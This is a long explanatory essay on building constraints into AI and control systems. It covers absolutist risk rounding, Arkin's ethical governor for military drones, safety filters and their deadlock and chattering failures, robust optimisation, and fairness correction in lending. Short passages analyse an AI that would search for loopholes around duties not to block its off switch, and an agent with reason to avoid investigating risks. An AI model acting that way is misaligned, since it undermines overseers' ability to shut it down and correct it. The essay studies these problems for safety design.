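The first argument is that a shocking plan is evidence that the AI has the wrong goals. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either people would want this on reflection, or the AI has the wrong goals. If the prior probability was one in a million that people would want it and one in a hundred that the AI had the wrong goals, the plan is about 10,000 times as likely to come from wrong goals. A ban on mass killing would therefore almost always improve the AI's behaviour, even though the designers can't prove that mass killing is never best.

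A constraint could also help with an AI whose reasoning is correct by its own standards. A system that maximises well-being might want to replace humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, but if it concludes that this is false, it may discard the belief or draw strange conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it. A constraint lets the AI keep accurate beliefs and still refuse to replace humanity.

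Barrington adds that a constraint would let an AI explore the real world without trying disastrous actions even once. The AI would miss little useful knowledge, because such actions are very unlikely to be the best ones. A constraint could also make shutdown easier. Earlier proposals tried to make an AI exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, which is hard to achieve. An absolutist AI could prefer to keep running but have duties not to interfere with the switch and to shut down when someone presses it.

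That last proposal would leave the AI with a reason to look for loopholes, as Barrington accepts. Nearest unblocked strategies therefore remain a problem, and the duties would have to be precise and properly instilled by training.

### Rounding the risk

Barrington's formal model scores every act on its expected deontic weight, which measures how seriously the act is expected to violate the agent's duties, and on its ordinary expected value. The agent rounds the first score to the nearest multiple of some number n and chooses the act with the best rounded score. If acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value.

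Let each killing have a weight of −1, and let n be 0.1:

| Act | Expected weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shops (one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone) | −0.0000001 | 0 |
| Take a 1% risk of killing one person | −0.01 | 0 |
| Kill one person for certain | −1 | −1 |
| Take a 1% risk of killing 1,000 people | −10 | −10 |

The agent can drive to the shops, because the risk rounds to zero. Barrington's model rounds the probability and the harm together, so it distinguishes the second and fourth acts, which a rule that ignored all small probabilities would treat alike.

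The model also gives an answer when every option carries a serious risk. Suppose one act has a 30% chance of killing someone, and another has a 30.1% chance but would cure a billion headaches. Both risks round to −0.3, so the model picks the second act because it cures the headaches. A strict order would pick the first because its risk is 0.1 percentage points lower. A lexicographic objective needs this coarser measure to avoid paralysis. But rounding creates a sharp threshold, since a 4.9% risk rounds to zero and a 5.1% risk rounds to −0.1, which no amount of value can outweigh. Barrington accepts this because an agent that could always justify a little more risk would not be an absolutist.

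Jackson and Smith's problem returns if an agent splits a forbidden risk into permitted pieces. If twenty-five acts each carry a 4% risk of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, but together the acts are expected to kill one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent would then need a reliable record of its past risks, and a company running thousands of copies would need a record shared between them.

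Barrington also shows that such an agent doesn't maximise expected value. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it causes many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling only frightens her and no other lives are at stake. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. His duty would forbid him to pull if he knew the first chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to frighten Amber if he knew it wasn't. But he doesn't know, so the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and the lives at stake make pulling the better choice.

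This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an act is right whichever way an uncertain fact turns out, it is also right before anyone knows the fact. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom, which the council's noise limit violates. Critics say that agents who break such principles can be led into choices that are certain to leave them worse off. Barrington replies that "worse off" here means having a worse outcome, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone.

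The reply leaves a practical worry. Ronnie does better by his own standards if he doesn't look in the chamber, because looking would stop him from pulling the trigger no matter what he found. An AI built on this model could likewise have a reason not to investigate a risk that currently rounds to zero. Designers would probably need to give it a separate duty to investigate.

Barrington outlines two ways to train such a system. One is to base the reward on the risk taken as well as the result. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing a patient, the AI loses reward for prescribing it even when it works. Barrington argues that because such an AI would still be maximising its reward, it would have no incentive to abandon its duties to get more. But calculating the reward requires estimating the risk of each act, which is difficult for the rare disasters that the constraint is meant to prevent.

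The other way is to train two modules. A maximiser proposes actions to earn as much reward as it can, and a vetoer enforces the absolute constraint by filtering out actions with an unacceptable risk. The maximiser can affect the world only through the vetoer, so Barrington expects it to learn that forbidden actions earn nothing and to stop proposing them.

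## The case for a separate safety filter

Robotics researchers tried something like Barrington's vetoer more than a decade earlier. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that checks each lethal action a military robot proposes before the robot can carry it out. The name comes from the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

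The governor holds a list of prohibitions and obligations, written as logical conditions. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and the obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If an attack meets these conditions, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep collateral damage low enough given the target's military importance. If the attack doesn't meet the conditions, or the search finds no suitable option, the governor blocks the attack and reports why, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

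Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where the mission allowed attacks, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that left both buildings undamaged but might have killed the people in the taxi.

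Each rule has a plain-language description, so a lawyer could read the list without understanding the rest of the robot's software. But the rules depend on the robot identifying its targets accurately, which Arkin and colleagues call a major assumption. If the robot mistakes a hospital for a barracks, the ban on attacking hospitals won't prevent the attack.

Arkin's group did not expect the governor to be a drone's only ethical safeguard. The simulated drone tried to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to block, but a real drone's controller would probably have ethical constraints of its own. Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that the group had developed a version of the governor for health care, and told the technology writer Paul Hyman that it was unclear whether the US Defense Department would use the military one.

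### Safety filters on aircraft and robots

In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 fighter while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the safety filters of control engineering.

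A safety filter checks the commands a controller sends, passes on the safe ones and changes any that would lead to disaster. The controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, and the filter doesn't depend on how it works. The controller's designers can therefore give it an objective that covers only the task.

The separation also makes safety easier to check. Commercial aviation counts a failure as extremely improbable only if its chance is about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network meets that standard. A filter is generally simpler to verify because it ignores how well the aircraft does its job. Verifying the filter doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence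 in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

The F-16 filter that saved the student acted only when a crash was close. Other filters use control barrier functions, which slow a system down smoothly as it approaches the edge of a safe region. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using these functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

### The largest safe set

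*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) sets out the ideas that these filters share. The failure set contains every state that the designers forbid, such as a collision. A system outside this set may still be in one of Thomas and colleagues' irrecoverable states, so staying out of the set for now is not enough.

Suppose a lorry is heading for a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared but can't steer. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second that is 40 metres, so a lorry 30 metres from the wall hasn't crashed yet but will. A safe set is a set of states outside the failure set in which the system can remain forever. The largest safe set is the viability kernel, written Ω*. For the lorry, Ω* contains every state in which it is at least v²/10 metres from the wall.

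Safe sets smaller than Ω* are easy to find. A parked lorry is safe, and so is a robot that never moves, but Hsu and colleagues point out that customers may return such a robot. The least restrictive filter allows every action that keeps the system inside Ω* and replaces every other action with one that does. It would let the lorry accelerate towards the wall as long as it could still stop in time.

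In practice, a filter needs a fallback, such as braking hard. One common design simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback and allows the action only if the simulation ends in a safe state. If the simulation is accurate, the fallback that worked in the last check is still available at the next step, so the system always has a safe option.

The exact way to find Ω* is to calculate a safety value for every state:

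V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of the worst-case V(s′) }.

Here g(s) is the margin before failure, which is negative inside the failure set, and s′ is the next state. The worst case covers disturbances such as wind or worn parts. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts optimally and the disturbances are as bad as possible, so Ω* contains the states where V(s) is zero or more.

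This calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, six variables give a trillion states, and each extra variable multiplies that by 100. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables, fewer than most useful robots have. Engineers therefore accept a smaller safe set or approximate the largest one.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

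Oh and colleagues prove that, contrary to a common assumption, a filter need not make a learning system perform worse if the filter is the least restrictive one and the agent trains with it.

They require the agent to have no chance at all of entering the failure set, whereas a constrained Markov decision process usually limits only average harm. An action counts as safe in state s if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. The filter φ receives the state s and a proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) that meets two conditions:

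- φ(s, a) is always safe.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

During training, the agent proposes a, the environment responds to φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for φ(s, a). The theorem has three parts:

- **Safety:** whatever the agent tries during training, it never enters the failure set.
- **Convergence:** a learning algorithm that would settle on a solution without the filter also does so with it, given the usual conditions, such as enough exploration.
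- **Performance:** the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter in the real one, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The agent starts inside Ω*, and every action the filter outputs keeps it there, so the agent is safe at every step. Learning converges because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary learning problem, with fixed rules and bounded rewards.

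For performance, consider the value of a state under the best policy in the filtered environment:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Here V measures future reward, not the safety margin. The reward for the action taken is r, the discount factor is γ, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The agent may propose any action, but the filter returns only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The agent therefore has the same options as if it chose directly from the safe actions, so its value satisfies the same equation as the value of the best policy that never fails. Because γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, and the two values are equal.

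Markgraf and colleagues compared filters inside the policy with filters in the environment. A later study by Oh and colleagues adds a comparison with the best policy that never fails, which is possible because their filter blocks nothing that is safe. That policy may still earn less reward than an unsafe one.

### Why the filter must be there during training

The theorem doesn't require the filter to choose good replacements. Suppose a filter with the complete list of weak bridges replaces plans A and B with plan E, which keeps the lorry at the depot. A program that trains with this filter earns 20 points for proposing A or B and 90 for proposing C, so it learns to propose C. A program that trained without the filter still proposes A, so adding the filter afterwards leaves the lorry at the depot.

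Both programs use the same filter, but the theorem covers only the first, in which the policy trains with the filter in the loop and then runs with that same filter. The theorem is therefore consistent with the claim that filtering a finished optimiser's choices works badly.

The filter must also classify plans correctly as safe or unsafe. With the flawed list, the program still chooses B. If the filter is too strict and blocks C as well, the best remaining plan is D, with 70.

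*Safety Filtering While Training* compares the two arrangements on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, but part of the course lay just outside the permitted area. The maximum return was 250. Some policies trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. Others trained with a filter. They started each attempt from a safe state and received a penalty proportional to the square of the size of each correction the filter made.

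| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, none of the trained policies broke the drone's safety limits in the final tests. Adding the filter only after training lowered the first policy's return by about 22 points. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of those points, and training with a simple penalty recovered 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to respect the limits at all. Returns varied by about 14 points or more between tests, so the difference between 214 with the filter and 210 with the penalty is weak evidence that training with the filter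 works better.

The policy in the third row had come to depend on its filter, and its return collapsed to 31.2 when the filter was removed. A larger correction penalty mostly prevented this, but every policy broke the limits when it flew without a filter. The filter also made each training step take about five times as long.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a small two-wheel-drive car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The car's sensors gave 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second. That was far too many to calculate Ω* exactly, so they trained neural networks to estimate the safety value and to act as a fallback.

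Two filters used these networks. The value-based filter overrode any action that was unsafe according to the estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without an accident. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this filter didn't depend on the estimate being right.

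One baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm whose only safety measure was that a violation ended the attempt and so cut off further reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep expected violations within a set limit. Each method had five runs with different random seeds.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had fewer than either baseline, but it still had some because its estimates were imperfect. In the Goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimisation earned much less in the same training time and caught up only with further training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it wasted less time driving into the wall.

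These results fit the theorem, but they don't test it exactly, because neither filter was the least restrictive one. The violation counts also leave out the training of the fallback, which took two million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. That much training is easier to justify if the filter serves many tasks. Oh and colleagues say engineers need to build the filter only once, provided the environment's behaviour and the failure set don't change.

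### Filters that a system learns

A humanoid robot has too many joints for most exact methods, and its designers may have no reliable formula for how it moves. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the whole filter from experience. One neural network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Another changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping that estimate within the limit. They train the task policy through this filter, using only the ordinary task reward.

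The method also handles cases where no safe action exists, which Oh and colleagues' theorem leaves out. If someone pushes the robot hard towards a person, the filter favours the action with the lowest predicted harm. In simulation, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person.

Zhang and colleagues tested a learned safety filter on a simulated robot with 29 joints over 4,096 walks near protected areas. With the filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of walks, failing about twice, compared with 80.37% without a filter. It kept 97% of its unfiltered return. A simpler, hand-designed filter did almost as well, with 99.71% safety and about the same return. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, the learned filter kept it out of the protected areas 85.45% of the time, compared with 84.52% for the safest hand-designed filter and 21.53% with no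 filter.

Training the policy through the filter improved results here too. In a version of the Circle task, a policy that didn't learn to account for the filter had an average return of 9.0 instead of 19.2, and a safety rate of 98.4% instead of 100%. A new policy trained through an existing learned filter did nearly as well as the original, which supports the claim that engineers can reuse a filter, at least for the same task.

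Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to a perfect version of their filter, but say that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller". Their networks make errors, and the estimate of future harm gives less weight to harm that comes later. They also tried the controller on a real robot, with boxes in place of a person, but collected no safety statistics.

With the learned filter, the task objective contains no safety weight, but the filter's designer still has to choose one. Training penalises the filter separately for changing an action and for predicted harm. In a simple test with a point moving along a line, cutting the maximum harm penalty to half its usual value lowered the safety rate only from 100% to 99.99%, but cutting it to a quarter lowered the rate to 0.01%.

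### When "unsafe" is an ethical judgement

All these guarantees assume that someone can specify the failure set, which is fairly easy for hitting a wall or the ground but much harder for telling a lie or charging an unfair price. When the insurer charged customers more because of their names, each quote looked acceptable by itself. The problem appears only when someone compares quotes for customers who differ only in name. A filter could examine the whole set of prices, but its designers would first have to decide which differences were unfair.

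*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to conversations between people and AI systems. In its example, an assistant's answer could lead to an accident with a microwave, so the filter changes the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter must predict what the person will do after reading the answer, just as an aircraft's filter predicts where the aircraft will fly. People are harder to predict than aircraft, and the harm may depend on facts they haven't mentioned.

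Requiring zero risk causes the same trouble as an absolute ban on risking a death. Almost any advice could contribute to an injury, so if the failure set includes every injury, Ω* may be empty, and then the theorem no longer applies. Allowing a small risk brings back the problem of adding up risks over many decisions.

A filter also needs a safe fallback. The simulated car can stop, and a chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. But if someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack, a refusal could be fatal. In such cases the fallback has to be a good answer, so the filter needs much of the knowledge and judgement that its designers hoped to leave to the main system.

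Checking from outside has a more general limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient external filters cannot catch everything harmful that some language models could produce.

Some ethical rules are nevertheless close to physical ones. Arkin's governor mainly needs an accurate map and a reliable estimate of the blast to keep an attack away from a hospital. But to recognise that a soldier is surrendering, it has to interpret the soldier's intentions, which can't be done by calculating stopping distances.

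## What happens to a plan that is corrected after it is made

A safety filter usually changes a command as little as it can. This suits a good plan with one bad step, such as a turn taken slightly too fast. It works less well if the plan was made without considering the safety requirement, because the steps that need changing may not be the ones that violate it.

### A robot stuck behind a wall

Suppose a robot is heading for a goal at (0, 0). A thin wall runs from x = −5 to x = 5, and the face nearest the robot is at y = 4. The robot's controller doesn't account for the wall and steers straight for the goal, commanding a velocity of (−x, −y) at the point (x, y). A filter cancels any motion into the wall and leaves the rest unchanged.

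The robot starts at (2, 6) and reaches the wall at about (1.33, 4), where the controller outputs a velocity of (−1.33, −4). The filter removes the downward part, so the robot slides left. It slows down as it nears x = 0 and settles at (0, 4). There the controller's output is entirely downward and the filter cancels all of it, so the robot remains safe but four units short of the goal.

A planner that takes the wall into account goes round the right-hand end, a journey of about 10 units. Its first step is to the right, whereas the original first step, which the filter allowed, was to the left. The detour has to take the robot further from the goal than it was at the start, because the robot starts 6.3 units from the goal and the ends of the wall are 6.4 units from it. A filter that stays as close as possible to the controller's commands won't produce such a detour, since every command is to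 move closer to the goal.

The robot gets stuck from any starting point at a height of y = 6 between x = −7.5 and x = 7.5, so the one used here isn't unusually bad either.

### Dead ends that filters create

Control engineers call this deadlock, and it can also happen with control barrier functions, which many robot filters use. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter then makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

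dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with h, so the system slows down as it approaches and never crosses. While the robot is above the wall, h can be y − 4. With α(h) = h, the filter slows the robot from the start, and it travels in a straight line from (2, 6) to (0, 4). With α(h) = 5h, the filter does nothing until y = 5, but the robot still ends up at (0, 4).

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, analysed a controller that computes the smallest command that makes progress towards the goal and obeys the barrier condition. If no command does both, the controller obeys only the barrier condition. They proved that such a controller can make the system come to rest away from the goal, and that some of these resting points are stable, so the system returns to them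 after a small push.

Their example has a goal at the origin and one round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce 3x² + y²/2, which weights sideways errors six times as heavily as vertical ones. Robots that started near the top of the obstacle got stuck there, and even one that started at (4, 4) failed to reach the goal. Sliding off the top would bring a robot lower, but the extra sideways error would outweigh the gain. If both directions counted equally, the robot would slip round the obstacle unless it approached exactly along the line x = 0. A flat wall is worse than a round obstacle because sliding along it brings the robot no lower.

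Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied a plain filter added to a finished controller that would always reach the goal on its own. The unwanted resting points all lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter exactly cancels the controller's push. Changing h or α doesn't move them, just as changing α made no difference at the wall. In systems with two state variables, a bounded obstacle always creates at least one such point, though it may be unstable, so that hardly any path leads to it. But Mestres and colleagues give an obstacle for which every such controller has a stable unwanted resting point once the filter is added. Some filtered systems loop forever or drift away without limit, although engineers can often prevent this by tuning the filter.

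### Getting out of a dead end

As the robot nears the obstacle, Reis and colleagues' remedy rotates the function that the controller is designed to reduce, so that the function no longer pushes the robot straight into the boundary. Under their assumptions, this removes every resting point on the boundary, and in their simulations all the robots reached the goal.

Another remedy is to make the filter account for where the robot is heading. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) tests this on a star-shaped obstacle with a notch. Under an ordinary barrier filter, robots got stuck in the notch, including some that started far away. When the filter also had to keep each robot's predicted path safe, every robot went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

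Designers can also train the controller with its filter in place, as in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026). Before training, the filtered controller had a stable resting point at the edge of a round obstacle, where it could get stuck. After training, every simulated path reached the goal, and the pattern of paths suggested that only an unstable resting point remained.

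A plan made without accounting for an obstacle can sometimes be rescued, but these methods do this by letting it influence where the robot heads before the obstacle blocks its path. The correction therefore has to do the planning that the original controller left out.

Putting the requirement into the optimisation isn't always enough either. Reis and colleagues' original controller considered the goal and the obstacle together and still got stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes efforts to prevent deadlock both in separate filters and in combined controllers like this one. A robot that takes the wall into account but always chooses the permitted step that brings it closest to the goal will also stop at (0, 4). To get round the wall, it has to compare whole routes, or have learned from experience that moving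 away from the goal can help it get there later.

### Chattering

The robot at the wall slides smoothly because its filter removes exactly the motion into the wall. Other filters may push the system back from the boundary, which makes it oscillate (called chattering) if the controller doesn't take the filter into account.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that a standard predictive filter makes chattering worse because it minimises only its current correction. It checks that a safe path exists, but it can let a drone fly very close to a limit and then have to make a large correction. Chattering can even cause violations, because the filter's guarantee assumes that its model of the drone is accurate to within a known error, and that may stop being true when the commands change faster than they did in the flights used to build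 the model.

Their filter minimises the total correction over the next M steps instead. On a small real drone, looking 10 steps ahead reduced the average swing near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter has to predict the controller's next commands, so it must be able to run the controller in simulation. It therefore loses some of the independence that makes a separate filter attractive.

The same three researchers also tried changing the controller. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports real flights in which a drone flew a figure of eight with its filter on, where a perfect flight would have scored 375. A policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty averaged 263.5. One trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections averaged 316.1, and its commands changed less abruptly. But a policy trained without the filter, with only a penalty for breaking the limits, averaged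 311.7 and had the smoothest commands of the three. As in the simulated flights, most of the benefit came from training the policy to take account of the limits, whether or not the filter was used in training.

### Plans that lie exactly on a limit

The planner that goes round the wall has a different weakness. Its shortest route touches the end of the wall at (5, 4). If the wall is really 0.1 units longer than the map shows, the robot reaches (5, 4) and turns towards the goal, but the wall blocks it. The filter prevents a collision by cancelling the downward motion, so the robot slides left along the wall to the same dead end at (0, 4). Aiming for (5.2, 4) would avoid this and make the journey only about 3% longer.

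The best permitted plan often lies exactly on a limit, because an optimiser goes right up to any limit that stops it from doing better. This is especially common in linear programs, where the objective is a weighted sum of the quantities to be chosen and the limits apply to such sums. If a linear program with non-negative quantities has a best solution, at least one best solution is at a corner, where several limits meet.

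Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski give an example in *Robust Linear Optimization*. A company makes a drug from an active ingredient that it can extract from either of two raw materials. The second material is supposed to contain twice as much of the ingredient per kilogram and costs slightly less than twice as much, which makes the ingredient 0.05% cheaper. The optimiser's plan is therefore to buy only the second material and use all of the ingredient extracted from it, for a predicted profit of $8,820.

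But the ingredient content of the second material varies by 2% either way, compared with 0.5% for the first. Suppose half of all batches are 2% too weak. When a batch is weak, the company can repair the plan by making 2% less of the drug, but its profit falls to about $6,900 because it has already paid for the raw material. Its average profit across all batches is about $7,850.

A plan that allows for the weakest possible batches buys only the first material and guarantees a profit of $8,295. This is less than the original plan's projected profit but more than the repaired plan earns on average. Cutting production could not have led to this plan, because the mistake was in the choice of material. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that in some problems no small adjustment makes the original solution acceptable, and it has to be "completely reshaped".

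### Tiny errors in standard problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how common such fragility is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. They assumed that coefficients such as 8.598819 were measurements or estimates that nobody could know so precisely, and changed them at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's required value. In six of these the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

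One of PILOT4's constraints helps explain why such a small error can matter so much. It requires that a quantity of about 104,958, minus several others that total about 104,935, be at least 23.4. The solution meets this requirement with no margin. If the subtracted terms are 0.1% larger than assumed, the result falls by about 105, which is four and a half times the required minimum.

These requirements were constraints from the start, so filtering late did not cause the failures. A filter that used the same coefficients would have passed the same solutions. As with the optimiser's curse, the search used figures that were slightly wrong and returned a solution that depended on them.

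### Safety margins and robust optimisation

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as passing the wall at a distance. Robust optimisation works out what margin each constraint needs. The designer specifies a set U of values that the uncertain data might take, and the optimiser considers only solutions that satisfy every constraint for every value in U. If a constraint is a·x ≤ b and the coefficients a are uncertain, it becomes

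a·x ≤ b for every a in U.

For the drug company, this means calculating with the lowest ingredient content each material might have. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) report in *Robust optimization* that protecting the solutions to the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

Protection can worsen the result more in other problems. The same paper describes an antenna made of 40 rings, where the optimiser chooses how strongly to amplify each ring. The response has to be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as low as possible in the others. The table gives the highest response in the unwanted directions. Where the amplification had errors, the figures are taken across 100 simulated antennas.

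| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Protected against likely errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Protected against the worst case | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The ordinary design has the best predicted response but is useless in practice, because it must rely on enormous signals that almost cancel out, as the large numbers in PILOT4 do. The protected designs' predicted response is several times higher, but they do achieve it.

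The middle row does better than the bottom one because independent errors rarely all take their worst values at once. The designer therefore requires only that the average of a·x plus Ω standard deviations stay within the limit. If the errors are normally distributed, setting Ω to 5.24 keeps the chance of breaking any one constraint below one in a million. This guarantee depends on knowing how the errors are distributed, whereas the worst-case version needs only their maximum size.

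*Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and Den Hertog, 2017) calls excessive caution the main disadvantage of robust optimization. The method is too cautious partly because its standard version requires every constraint to hold in every scenario, even if a small violation would do little harm.

Filters need margins too, and their designers also have to choose how large to make them. In the real drone tests, the researchers measured errors of up to 0.127 in the filter's model. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter to allow for only 0.052, which was the average error plus three standard deviations. A larger margin would have covered more of the errors but left the drone less room to fly.

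A safety margin on the lorry's weight may prevent a collapse if a bridge is slightly weaker than the records say, but it doesn't protect the canal bridge, which is missing from the list.

Chattering is therefore the failure most directly caused by adding a filter late, since it largely disappears once the controller accounts for the limits. Deadlock is a risk whenever a system corrects or chooses one step at a time, which a late filter that changes only forbidden steps always does. Brittleness comes from optimising hard against an imperfect model, and it affects a built-in constraint as much as a filter.

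## Fairness in prediction as a test: correcting a model afterwards or training it under the constraint

When a filter corrects a robot step by step, each correction affects the next step, and the robot can deadlock. Separate loan decisions don't affect each other in this way, so they are a cleaner test of whether correcting a finished system reduces its performance. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have run this test many times. They require a model that predicts, for example, who will repay a loan to treat groups of people alike in some measurable respect. They can train the model under this requirement, or train it for accuracy alone and adjust its decisions afterwards.

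### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a requirement called equalized odds and a way to meet it without retraining. Let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. Let Ŷ be 1 if the lender approves the loan, and let A be the applicant's group. Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

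The two groups then have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same rate among people who would default. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement, applies only to people who would repay.

Suppose a lender has 200 blue applicants and 200 green ones, and half of each group would repay. A finished model gives each applicant a high, medium or low score.

| Applicants | High | Medium | Low |
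|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, would repay | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Blue, would default | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Green, would repay | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Green, would default | 20 | 20 | 60 |

If the lender approves only applicants with high scores, it approves 80% of the blue applicants who would repay but only 60% of the green ones. To equalise the odds, it can lower the threshold for green applicants to medium, which means approving 85 who would repay and 40 who would default. It then has to match those figures for blue applicants, which it can do by approving everyone with a high score and a random quarter of the rest. That quarter adds 5 who would repay and 20 who would default.

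| Rule | Blue approved (repay / default) | Green approved (repay / default) | Wrong decisions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 80 / 20 | 60 / 20 | 100 |
| Most accurate threshold for each group | 80 / 20 | 85 / 40 | 95 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 / 20 | 80 / 36 | 96 |
| Equalized odds | 85 / 40 | 85 / 40 | 110 |

Equalized odds is expensive here because the scores are less informative about green applicants, and the lender has to judge blue applicants equally badly. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it gives the lender a reason to collect better information about green applicants. The random approvals are harder to defend, because two blue applicants with the same score can get different decisions. The equal opportunity rule also approves some applicants at random in this example (four in five green applicants with medium scores), but it wouldn't need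 to if the scores were finely graded.

Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They compared the profit under each rule with the profit from using the most profitable threshold for each group. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8% and equalized odds kept 80.2%. Demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of every group, kept 69.8%.

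The requirement causes those losses, and a lender that trained a new model under the same requirement would usually incur some loss too. The dispute is over whether correcting a model afterwards adds a further loss.

### The case against correcting afterwards

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where correcting a model afterwards adds a very large error. Half of all loan applicants would repay. The lender knows two things about each applicant, their group A and one other fact X, each coded as 0 or 1. A matches the true outcome Y (whether the applicant would repay) with probability 1 − ε, and X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same outcome, A and X are independent.

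If ε is 0.1, A is right 90% of the time and X 80% of the time. There are four kinds of applicant:

| A | X | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 3% |

The most accurate model approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, which is everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It therefore doesn't use X and is right 90% of the time, but it violates equalized odds as badly as possible.

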